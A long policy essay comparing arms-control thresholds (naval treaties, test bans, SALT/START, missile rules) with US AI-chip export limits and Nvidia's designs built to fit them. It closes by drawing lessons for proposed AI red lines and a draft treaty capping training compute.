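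A processing performance of 4,800 was now enough on its own to bring a data-centre chip under the strictest controls, so both the A800 and the H800 were covered. The rule also added *performance density*, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have avoided the threshold by selling customers more, smaller chips. Half an A100, for example, would have a processing performance of only 2,496 but the same density as a whole one, about 6.0. The strictest controls applied to any chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a processing performance of at least 1,600.

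A second tier covered weaker data-centre chips with either a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters had to notify the government before sending these chips to China, and officials could object.

Nvidia also designed chips to fit the new limits. The H20 had a processing performance of 2,368, just over one per cent below the 2,400 threshold, and a density of about 2.9, so it was outside both tiers. The rule exempted chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres if they scored below 4,800. Nvidia's most powerful gaming card, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,285, and in December 2023 the company released a version for China that scored about 4,707.

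### What the H20 kept

A developer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100 on tasks limited by processing performance, which include much of training. But the 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, which was about a fifth higher on the H20 than on the H100. Link speed was no longer a criterion, so Nvidia could also restore it to the full 900 gigabytes per second.

Memory bandwidth matters most during *inference*, when a trained model answers users. The model produces its answer one small piece of text at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each piece. An H20 can read a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can be faster for a single user. When a chip answers many users at once, each reading of the parameters serves all of them, and processing performance becomes the limit again.

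The rule thus restricted training much more than inference. Officials had broadly intended this in 2023, since their stated concern was the training of advanced models with military uses. Inference grew more important with models like R1, which write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

### How quickly one government can change a limit

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned companies against redesigning chips around a particular export limit to enable AI work in China. If they did, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20 already fitted her description, yet the government did not require a licence to export it to China until April 2025, 16 months later.

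The Commerce Department replaced its first chip rule in about a year, which is fast by the standards of arms control. The Washington treaty of 1922 did not limit the number of cruisers, and the navies took eight years to agree on a cap. The United States and the Soviet Union took seven years to agree on a definition of a heavy missile. In both cases, closing the gap required the consent of governments that had built weapons to fit it. The Commerce Department acted faster because it needed no foreign consent and because the company using the gap was American and subject to its orders.

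The comparison with treaties is useful mainly for showing how designers respond to limits. Nvidia found what the rules left uncapped at least as quickly as any navy or missile manufacturer had. The case offers much less evidence about whether an agreed ceiling encourages its parties to build, because China never accepted the chip limits and could not treat them as an entitlement.

Chinese companies were buying the A100 before the rule and would very probably have gone on to buy the H100, so the thresholds did not create the demand. The A800 and H800 replaced better chips. Fear of a stricter rule may have brought some purchases forward. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including $4 billion for delivery in 2024. The October 2023 rule came before the 2024 deliveries. American officials had similarly hurried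 their large nuclear tests before the 150-kiloton limit took effect.

Because the government could revise the limit quickly, it could also loosen it easily. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to export the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July, after lobbying hard, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the resulting revenue. A treaty partner would have had grounds to object to either change, but this argument was mainly between the government, Congress and a company with billions of dollars at stake.

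By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. It had first warned companies about the H20, and in September 2025 it ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for China, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.

### The H200 and the chips that stayed in Hong Kong

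In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chip's processing performance is more than three times the 2022 rule's threshold, although Nvidia has since introduced two newer generations. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had exploited memory bandwidth with the H20. Both limits were slightly above the values for the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, so this time officials had set the limits to let existing products through.

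The new policy also capped the quantity of chips, which the 2022 and 2023 thresholds had not done. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and chips entering the country on their way to China faced a 25 per cent tariff.

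Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent received permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report cited in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*, but deliveries were much smaller. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that on 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" to China. His statement included Hong Kong, as Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) makes clear.

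China's controls were now stricter than those of the United States. In August, China allowed some deliveries under its own import licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 chips each, according to a source in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Two people told the same reporters that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong.

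That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of the H200 and related chips for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales covered 600,000 chips, the average price would be only $4,000. At a more plausible price of $25,000, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000. Earlier sales cannot explain the gap, since Kessler had counted hardly any exports by mid-July. Nvidia may not yet have recorded many of the chips as sold, or the sources may have overstated the number.

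Meanwhile, demand moved to a weaker product that American rules still allowed. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, chiefly for inference, at about $11,400 each, according to unnamed sources cited in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia warned its partners that they might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of what they requested. Buyers who expect rationing have reason to order more than they need, so the orders probably overstate demand.

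Some of the demand also went to Chinese manufacturers. Huawei has gained market share, though its chips and those of other Chinese makers generally trail Nvidia's, partly because separate American rules restrict chipmaking equipment. China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before 2022, but the export limits gave its companies a stronger commercial reason to cooperate.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, but did not explain why. Its forecast for the next quarter, quoted in Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips there. The day before Nvidia's announcement, the American government had moved to restrict chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US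 approval*. Officials had already described Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad in the 2023 rule, so this gap stayed open for at least three years, much longer than the gap Nvidia had found in the link-speed limit.

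## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below shows, for each case, how much room the limit left at the start, what grew outside it, what would probably have happened without it, and how people used it to justify weapons or win approval. It includes the American chip rules for comparison, although China never agreed to them.

| Limit | Room at the start | Main growth or improvement left open | Likely course without it | Use as justification or price of approval |
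|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Any number of cruisers up to 10,000 tons | Large cruisers | More battleships, somewhat larger cruisers | British minister blamed it for the cruiser race |
| London, 1930 | Large for the United States, small for Britain | "Light" cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons | More cruisers in total | Governments defended it as a saving |
| Anglo-German, 1935 | Large for Germany | Little, as Germany left much of its allowance unused | Much the same German fleet | Let Germany build openly; gave France a pretext |
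| Test ban, 1963 | No limit underground | Underground tests | Tests above and below ground | Promises of vigorous testing won over the Joint Chiefs |
| NPT, 1970 | No limit on civilian nuclear material | Enrichment and reprocessing | Probably more weapons programmes | Iran cites its "inalienable right" |
| SALT I, 1972 | No new silos, some extra submarine tubes | Warheads, accuracy, throw weight | The same American MIRVs, somewhat more Soviet launchers | Laird wanted Trident and the B-1 in return |
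| ABM, 1972 | None for the American plan, some for the Soviet Union | Offensive missiles | Larger missile defences, if affordable | Nixon used Safeguard as a bargaining chip |
| Threshold test ban, 1974 | Any number of tests up to 150 kilotons | Accuracy, smaller warheads | Some larger tests | Reagan's officials cited it to defend testing |
| SALT II, 1979 | Ample for MIRVs, none for the Soviet total | MIRVs, accuracy, cruise missiles | Possibly more warheads per missile | Ford spoke of an "obligation"; supporters promoted the MX |
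| Missile exports, 1987 | Any missile below the threshold | Accurate short-range missiles | More long-range exports | South Korea used the standard to seek longer range |
| INF, 1987 | None | Conventional missiles on ships and aircraft | More ground-launched missiles | Russia exploited a testing exception |
| START I and New START | Little, except for Russian launchers after 2010 | Bomber weapons, modernization | Slower or smaller cuts | Obama promised modernization to win votes |
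| Chip exports, 2022 | Any chip below either threshold | Computing power behind slower links | Sales of better chips | Nvidia cited the government's "clear test" |

### Headroom was a poor guide to growth

Several governments with room to build under a ceiling did not use it all, which suggests that governments did not usually treat ceilings as targets. The United States never built the 54 extra submarine tubes that SALT I allowed, and it closed its only missile-defence site. Germany went to war with less than half of its capital-ship allowance in service. Russia stayed about 160 missiles and bombers below the New START ceiling. The Soviet Union did fill its 950 submarine tubes and built all 100 interceptors allowed around Moscow, but its own plans explain this at least as well as the ceilings.

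The largest increases came in weapons the limits did not count, such as cruisers in the 1920s and warheads in the 1970s. Limiting the obvious substitute, as START I did by counting warheads, seems to have mattered more than setting a low ceiling.

### Growth that the limits allowed, redirected or added

One agreement can affect different weapons in different ways, so the three claims about growth apply better to weapons than to whole treaties.

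The weakest claim, that a limit failed to prevent growth, fits America's MIRVs, its underground tests and Germany's navy after 1935. All three programmes were under way before the signing, and the agreements left them room to continue. The claim also fits much of the MIRV growth under SALT II.

There is stronger evidence that the limits redirected effort toward what they still allowed. The Washington treaty made the large cruiser the best warship most signatories could start building. The 1963 test ban moved Soviet testing underground, where the Soviets had done almost none before. Under the NPT, some countries probably stopped at enrichment or reprocessing plants when they would otherwise have continued towards a bomb. The missile and chip thresholds changed the products that manufacturers offered, though demand for missiles and chips already existed.

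The claim that an agreement added weapons has the fewest examples. The best is the American cruise missile, which officials wanted partly as something to trade in the next round of SALT. The 1963 safeguards may also have led to larger and more complicated underground tests. In both cases the pressure came from negotiation or domestic politics. The rush of large tests before March 1976 mostly moved tests earlier.

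### Weapons promised in return for consent

The best evidence for the strongest claim is the spending that officials promised in return for support. Without the 1963 treaty, Gilpatric would have had no reason to assure a sceptical senator about underground tests. Without SALT I, Laird would have had one less chance to demand Trident and the B-1.

The political mood of the early 1970s makes Laird's demand more significant. Kieninger cites the historian Francis Gavin, who argues that Nixon knew Americans had little desire for a more expensive arms race after years of war in Vietnam. Congress might have been harder to persuade if Laird had asked for new weapons without offering an agreement in return. Kieninger goes further and says the Interim Agreement forced the administration to put more resources into strategic weapons. But he adds that Soviet MIRVs were about to erode the American lead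 in warheads, which would have created much the same pressure without an agreement.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the armed services already wanted the weapons they asked for. A promise made during ratification also did not guarantee funding. Carter cancelled the B-1, though Trident survived.

None of the American cases clearly shows Congress refusing to fund a weapon before an agreement and then approving it because of the agreement, which would be better evidence. South Korea's 300-kilometre missiles come closest, but the threat from North Korea was another strong reason to allow them.

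### Why governments agree to weak limits

Alva Myrdal headed Sweden's disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982, according to the University of Maryland's *Myrdal, Alva 1902*. In a 1976 book she accused the superpowers of conniving to keep the buildup going, in effect by agreeing only to limits that required them to give up nothing. Kirkus Reviews quotes her description of SALT I as "a mutually agreed continuation".

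Nixon's private remarks support part of this. Kieninger reports that in August 1971 Nixon told his military chiefs "we are not gonna freeze ourselves". But the MIRV proposals of 1970 look more like rivalry than collusion, because each government offered a ban that would have hurt the other more than itself. *The Purposes of Arms Control* lists advantage over a rival as one of three main aims of negotiation, alongside disarmament and stability. A government seeking an advantage will try to keep its strongest capabilities outside the limits.

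Cameron (2020) finds a different common interest between the superpowers than Myrdal does. He argues that both feared that challenges to their joint dominance could lead to war between them, and that they used arms control to contain those challenges. This fits the NPT, under which they kept their own nuclear weapons and asked most other countries to go without.

Myrdal wanted non-aligned countries to press for disarmament through the United Nations and the negotiations in Geneva. A scholarly reviewer of her book *The Game of Disarmament* objected that she saw no dilemmas in the subject. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a serious one. Inspectors who can prove that a country is keeping an agreement may also discover its weaknesses. If proof requires too much access, the inspected country is safer without an agreement.

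They model a country that could arm in secret and a rival that watches it. A deal without inspectors works only if

*δ* × [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *δ* × *λ* × *G* − *k*.

Here *k* is the cost of trying to arm for one period, *λ* is the chance of succeeding in that period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects an unsuccessful attempt. *S* is the two sides' combined gain from a deal, and *G* is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapon than if the rival punishes the cheating. The discount factor *δ* weights future benefits slightly less than present ones. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

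With invented values of *δ* = 0.95, *λ* = 0.1, *k* = 0.2, *S* = 2 and *G* = 12, the rival must have at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting an attempt. If a more valuable weapon raises *G* to 15, the required chance rises to 61 per cent. When spies and satellites cannot provide that chance, the country has to admit inspectors. A deal is then possible only if the inspectors can learn enough to detect cheating without learning so much that the rival would rather exploit the information.

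Negotiators often limited large, visible objects because these limits were easier to verify. In 1932 the British Admiralty saw "no real doubt as to the facts" about how many ships a country had or the size of their guns. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. A similar plan to freeze missile forces failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded after satellites improved.

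Coe and Vaynman's model also gives a respectable reason for a high ceiling. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter less to a country that already has 100. But the model does not explain why SALT I left out MIRVs. Kissinger's scientific advisers thought the United States could verify a MIRV ban without inspectors, but Nixon did not want one.

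Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, explains disappointing agreements more simply. He thinks meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to upset it. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, good enough monitoring can deter cheating whatever the rival's aims. The INF Treaty also counts against Trachtenberg's claim, since the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated the missiles it covered while they were still adversaries.

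Schelling's 1985 complaint about the fixation on numbers applies well to the equal ceilings agreed at Vladivostok. He wanted limits to favour weapons that could survive a first strike but could not carry one out. That is difficult when satellites can count silos but cannot measure accuracy. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk quotes, he also called the ABM Treaty "the end point of successful arms control", but the INF Treaty proved him wrong in 1987.

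### The selection problem

Governments mostly sign limits they expect to meet. Suppose a navy with 60 submarines plans to build 30 more. It will readily accept a ceiling of 100 and will probably refuse one of 70. If it has 90 submarines ten years later, it has followed the plan it had before signing, so the treaty didn't encourage the growth and the navy deserves no praise for staying within the limit.

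Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, raise this problem against scholars who had found that states usually obey treaties even when nobody punishes violations. They compare those scholars to a school official who counts wrong notes at concerts to see whether cutting rehearsals has done harm. She hears few mistakes, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Judging a treaty likewise requires knowing how difficult it was to obey.

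They call this the *depth* of a treaty, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Their model of a trade agreement shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts them by 5 per cent holds if each country responds to cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the assumptions, but in any such model the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of a deeper treaty.

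Downs and colleagues judge both SALT agreements shallow. They calculate that SALT II allowed land-based missiles with MIRVs to increase by 40 per cent by 1985, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. They quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who saw "a remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and the two countries' planned programmes.

How deep a treaty was depends on the counterfactual. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the forces that existed at the signing or the rate at which they had been growing. SALT II was shallow compared with existing forces, but it may have been deeper compared with the growth rate, if Ford was right that the Soviet Union would otherwise have built more.

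The opposite mistake is possible with START and the INF Treaty. Both required large cuts, but Downs and colleagues warn that much of their apparent depth may be due to the end of the Soviet political system. They compare crediting the treaties for it to crediting NATO with the difference between Germany's behaviour during and after the Second World War.

They also call the Washington treaty the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most violations, which fits their theory. The Japanese cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20 per cent heavier than announced. But the powers met the treaty's most demanding requirement, which was to give up battleships, and cheated more on the weight of individual ships, which was hard to measure from outside. How easily others could detect a violation seems to have mattered as much as how much the treaty demanded.

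The selection problem also hides failed proposals. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009) describes the American Baruch plan of 1946, which would have given an international agency a near-monopoly over atomic energy and the right to make intrusive inspections. The Soviet Union was not interested because it was already working on its own bomb. Demanding proposals like this one rarely become treaties, so a survey of treaties understates how often governments refuse strong limits compared with how often they accept weak ones.

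### Evidence that could separate plans from effects

Plans from before the talks are useful only if officials were not already expecting an agreement. By 1975, for example, American estimates of future Soviet forces took SALT into account. Researchers would need earlier estimates, or separate plans for what to do if the talks succeeded and if they failed. Schlesinger's request for an extra $2 billion if SALT II failed is a rare example of a plan for failed talks.

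The evidence is clearer where the builders did not choose the limits. Nvidia's engineers had no say in the American thresholds, and India was outside the missile regime when it helped to develop the BrahMos. Their products were close to the limits because the limits influenced the designs. This is good evidence of redirection, but it does not show that a threshold made anyone want more missiles or chips.

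The Vladivostok ceiling was well above American plans, mostly because Ford needed equal numbers for both sides for political reasons. Yet the United States had added no missile launchers by 1979. This is evidence against the idea that countries treat a ceiling as a target, but it is weak evidence because the period was short and budgets were tight.

Developments after a limit ends can also help show what it restrained. A quick change, such as the American missile test just after the INF Treaty ended, suggests that the limit had been holding back weapons development. If growth is slow, as with American missile defences after 2002, cost and technology were probably restraints too.

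### Weak limits as stepping stones

Defenders of weak limits argue that these limits create the trust, data and inspections that governments need for stronger ones. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation can begin with undemanding agreements but expect deeper ones to require more enforcement. World trade followed this pattern. Governments authorized retaliation only once under the old trade agreement, then made authorization almost automatic when they adopted stricter rules in the 1990s.

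A rule can also improve when governments change what it measures. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged between 3 and 30 times the legal amount. New rules then required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily check. Ports could detain ships that lacked the right certificate, and compliance became almost perfect. Governments made a similar change when they moved from counting launchers under SALT I to counting warheads under START I.

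The history of nuclear testing gives the stepping-stone argument only limited support. The 1963 treaty did not provide for inspections, and it weakened public pressure for a complete ban. According to the National Academies, supporters saw the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions as a precedent for serious inspection because it allowed foreign observers to measure some groups of explosions. But the 1976 treaty did not take effect until 1990.

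When Carter's negotiators drafted a complete test ban in the late 1970s, they planned automatic seismic stations updated from equipment discussed in the early 1960s. They also dropped the old American demand for a fixed quota of compulsory inspections, having concluded that a cheater would never let inspectors in. Instead, a country could ask to inspect a suspicious event, and the other could refuse if it gave an explanation. Much of the draft therefore drew on the failed talks of 1958 to 1963, and little of it on signed treaties.

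In 1960, Eisenhower had proposed a better stepping stone, a ban on underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75 combined with joint research on how to lower that threshold. The Soviet Union accepted much of the plan, but relations collapsed that May after it shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The 1974 threshold had no comparable programme for lowering it.

SALT was more useful to START, because SALT II defined types of missile, limited the number of warheads on each and led the two governments to exchange data about their forces. But START's inspections drew more on the INF negotiations. Coe and Vaynman describe how the Americans first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they could not accept such inspections themselves and later asked for access to only one missile factory. Soviet leaders decided that their military had exaggerated the danger of inspections.

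Even if SALT was a step toward START, getting from one to the other also took a long time, and both arsenals grew enormously in between. Although the counting methods differ, when the START I reductions ended in 2001, the United States had roughly as many warheads as in 1972, and Russia had more than twice the Soviet Union's 1972 total.

Some limits never tightened. The 150-kiloton threshold never came down, and the later ban on all tests has not taken effect. The missile exporters added rules for lighter payloads but kept the 300-kilometre and 500-kilogram thresholds, and the United States loosened its treatment of drones. The NPT still sets no limit on civilian enrichment. None of the nuclear treaties discussed here limited missile accuracy, and the rules for counting bombers loosened between START I and New START.

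The number of parties may help explain this. Downs and colleagues note that large groups of countries tend to make shallow agreements, although they are not sure whether this is unavoidable. The pattern fits the NPT and the missile regime. But only two countries had to agree to lower the 150-kiloton threshold, and both had promised to keep negotiating.

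## Lessons for prohibitions on AI capabilities

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A *red line* is a proposed absolute prohibition on an AI capability, behaviour or use. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

Five weeks before the Call's deadline, governments had reached no such agreement. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres was asking for safeguards by a date well past that deadline.

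*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a red line partly to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Those treaties prohibit a whole category of weapon, as the INF Treaty did. But AI capabilities come in degrees. If governments banned systems that can break into a well-defended computer network unaided, a system that needed a little human help would remain legal. A red line of this kind works like a threshold, so the history of thresholds is relevant to it.

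The Call also proposed that the lines build on promises AI companies had already made. That would make agreement easier, but it risks the selection problem, since companies may have promised only what they expected to do anyway.

### The draft superintelligence treaty

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization concerned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The draft defines *artificial superintelligence* as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building it, and a technical body would run inspections.

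The main limits apply to *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and his co-authors would rather limit capabilities directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Computing power can at least be estimated in advance. The draft sets these limits:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, training is banned.
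- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers must give inspectors access to their code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, developers need no approval.
- For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, further training above 10<sup>23</sup> is banned.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore easily exceed the lower threshold but would find it impractical to exceed the upper one.

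The draft cites the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent for a numerical cap, and reasonably credits it with hindering work on larger warheads to some extent. But the limit left both countries free to improve missile accuracy, which mattered more than yield for destroying silos. A cap on training compute could fail in a similar way if developers can make better models without using more compute.

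### How much room the cap leaves

The 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP cap is below the amount of compute leading developers already use. By mid-2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained on 2,048 H800 chips, used about 3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At the same pace, that cluster would reach the cap in about 19 days and cost less than $2 million to rent.

The leading companies would therefore have no room under the limit for new models. Smaller developers would have some, as the United States did under the London treaty's cruiser ceiling, and they might treat 10<sup>24</sup> as a target. But under the draft, inspectors could refuse any run above 10<sup>22</sup>, whereas no country needed a rival's permission to build up to the naval or nuclear ceilings.

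The rule for existing models is more generous because it lets owners keep using them and train them further. DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 for $294,000, about 5 per cent of the cost of V3's main training run. If computing power was roughly proportional to cost, this step took about 1.6×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, just over the draft's limit. A slightly more efficient version would have been eligible for approval. The draft applies the limit to each run, so a developer could also ask to train the same model twice, using 9×10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each time. To prevent this, inspectors would have to notice the pattern and refuse the request.

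### What happens if training becomes more efficient

The most important uncapped dimension is efficiency. Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so they need fewer operations to produce a model of a given capability. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a training run at a fixed cap of *C* is equivalent to

*C* × *r*<sup>*t*</sup>

operations with today's methods. The table shows the result for a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

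| Years after the cap is set | Efficiency rises 3 times a year | Efficiency rises 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1 | 3×10<sup>24</sup> | 6×10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 9×10<sup>24</sup> | 3.6×10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 | 2.7×10<sup>25</sup> | 2.2×10<sup>26</sup> |
| 4 | 8.1×10<sup>25</sup> | 1.3×10<sup>27</sup> |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which Scher and colleagues use for their own planning. It is a historical trend and may not continue. The sixfold rate is an assumption, included to show how much the result depends on the pace of progress. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

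At the threefold rate, a permitted model would match the training of DeepSeek-V3 after one year. No government has yet signed the cap that Scher and his co-authors proposed, and because they based it on mid-2025 methods, it has probably already loosened by a factor of three or four.

The cap would still slow AI development compared with having no cap. Sevilla and Roldán estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four to five times a year, or 16 to 25 times over two years, on top of any gains in efficiency. A fixed cap would stop this growth even if it did nothing about efficiency. It would also give companies that cannot buy a bigger training run more reason to look for better methods. Huntington saw the same shift from quantity to quality in arms races without treaties.

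Lowering the cap each year could offset the gains for a while. At the threefold rate, it would have to fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to about 10<sup>23</sup> in two years, and to 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four. By then, 16 H100s could do in a week what the treaty had originally banned. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers could eventually do the same, and Scher and his co-authors doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

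For this reason the draft also restricts research. It would ban or closely supervise work on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and suggests that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models. Covering the whole field would be much harder, since the draft estimates that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

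These research limits are the draft's biggest departure from earlier arms control. SALT's negotiators did not limit missile accuracy, partly because satellites could not detect it. A new training method is no easier to detect, and one person can memorize it and take it out of a laboratory. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computing power alone would let capabilities rise through better methods. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, agrees that a compute cap alone will not pause progress, even if it is below what developers commonly use.

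### Computing power spent after training

A developer can also get better results from a finished model by using more computing power for each request. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters uses about two operations per parameter, or 2×10<sup>11</sup> FLOP, to produce each token (a small piece of text). A 1,000-token answer therefore takes 2×10<sup>14</sup> FLOP. Making 100 attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, takes 2×10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, 10,000 times as much. Solving half a million problems this way would take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same amount the draft bans for training, but none of it would count toward the cap.

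The draft's technical body would test models for unexpected improvements, including those from new ways of prompting old models, but it would not cap the computing power used to produce answers. Scher and colleagues explain that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking what an existing one is being used for. They accept that the agreement could weaken as computing after training becomes more important, so they want governments to act before models become capable enough to be dangerous in use.

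### Company laboratories and military sites

A red line that applied only to the release of AI products would still let companies use the same systems internally, where a powerful model might help design the next one. This would resemble how nuclear testing moved underground, where it attracted less public attention. The draft treaty avoids this problem for new models by limiting their training, regardless of who will use them. But it lets companies keep using their existing models, including internally, except for restricted research.

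Military use is a more difficult case. The draft covers military data centres but allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues allowed this exception because armed forces and intelligence agencies would otherwise probably object. They admit that unequal treatment could make the agreement seem unfair. The sensitive sites would also be an obvious place for a government to cheat.

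Recent talks on autonomous weapons suggest how strongly governments would resist a limit on military AI. Before a UN conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, seven countries proposed starting negotiations on rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without human control. The conference agreed only to spend two more years working on a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Countries had already discussed the subject for more than a decade, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026.

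A government might also promise new military AI programmes to win domestic support for a treaty on civilian ones. Kennedy made a similar bargain over underground tests, and Laird used SALT I to protect Trident and the B-1. There is no direct evidence for AI, because nobody has yet had to win votes for an AI treaty. But armed services that expect to lose one capability have usually asked for another.

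### Chips as a form of latency

The draft would let countries keep their AI chips and use them to run existing models, under inspection. This is one of its main attractions for governments that might join. It would also leave them able to break out of the agreement quickly, like a country with a civilian enrichment plant.

Under the draft's assumptions about chip performance, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than three hours and exceed 10<sup>26</sup> in two weeks. The hypothetical enrichment plant with 60 per cent uranium needed about nine days to make enough material for one bomb, and its owner would still have had to build the weapon. Training a model also takes preparation, and passing 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would not by itself produce a superintelligence. Even so, inspectors might have only days to raise an alarm and governments only days to respond.

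Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the loss of useful AI services would be too great. Under their draft, the two leading governments could instead cap chip production, and inspectors could require connections between chips that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to make training practical. The connections would have to be very slow, since Chinese developers trained large models on chips that Nvidia had redesigned to meet American link-speed limits.

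A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its larger chip clusters. These terms are much stricter than the NPT's, but North Korea's example suggests that a government determined to leave might ignore them.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, that it is harder to detect than nuclear weapons, and that experts disagree more about its danger. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful as a warning, because learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. Some of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons weaken the case that a limit on AI would encourage growth below it,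 while others make any such growth more dangerous.

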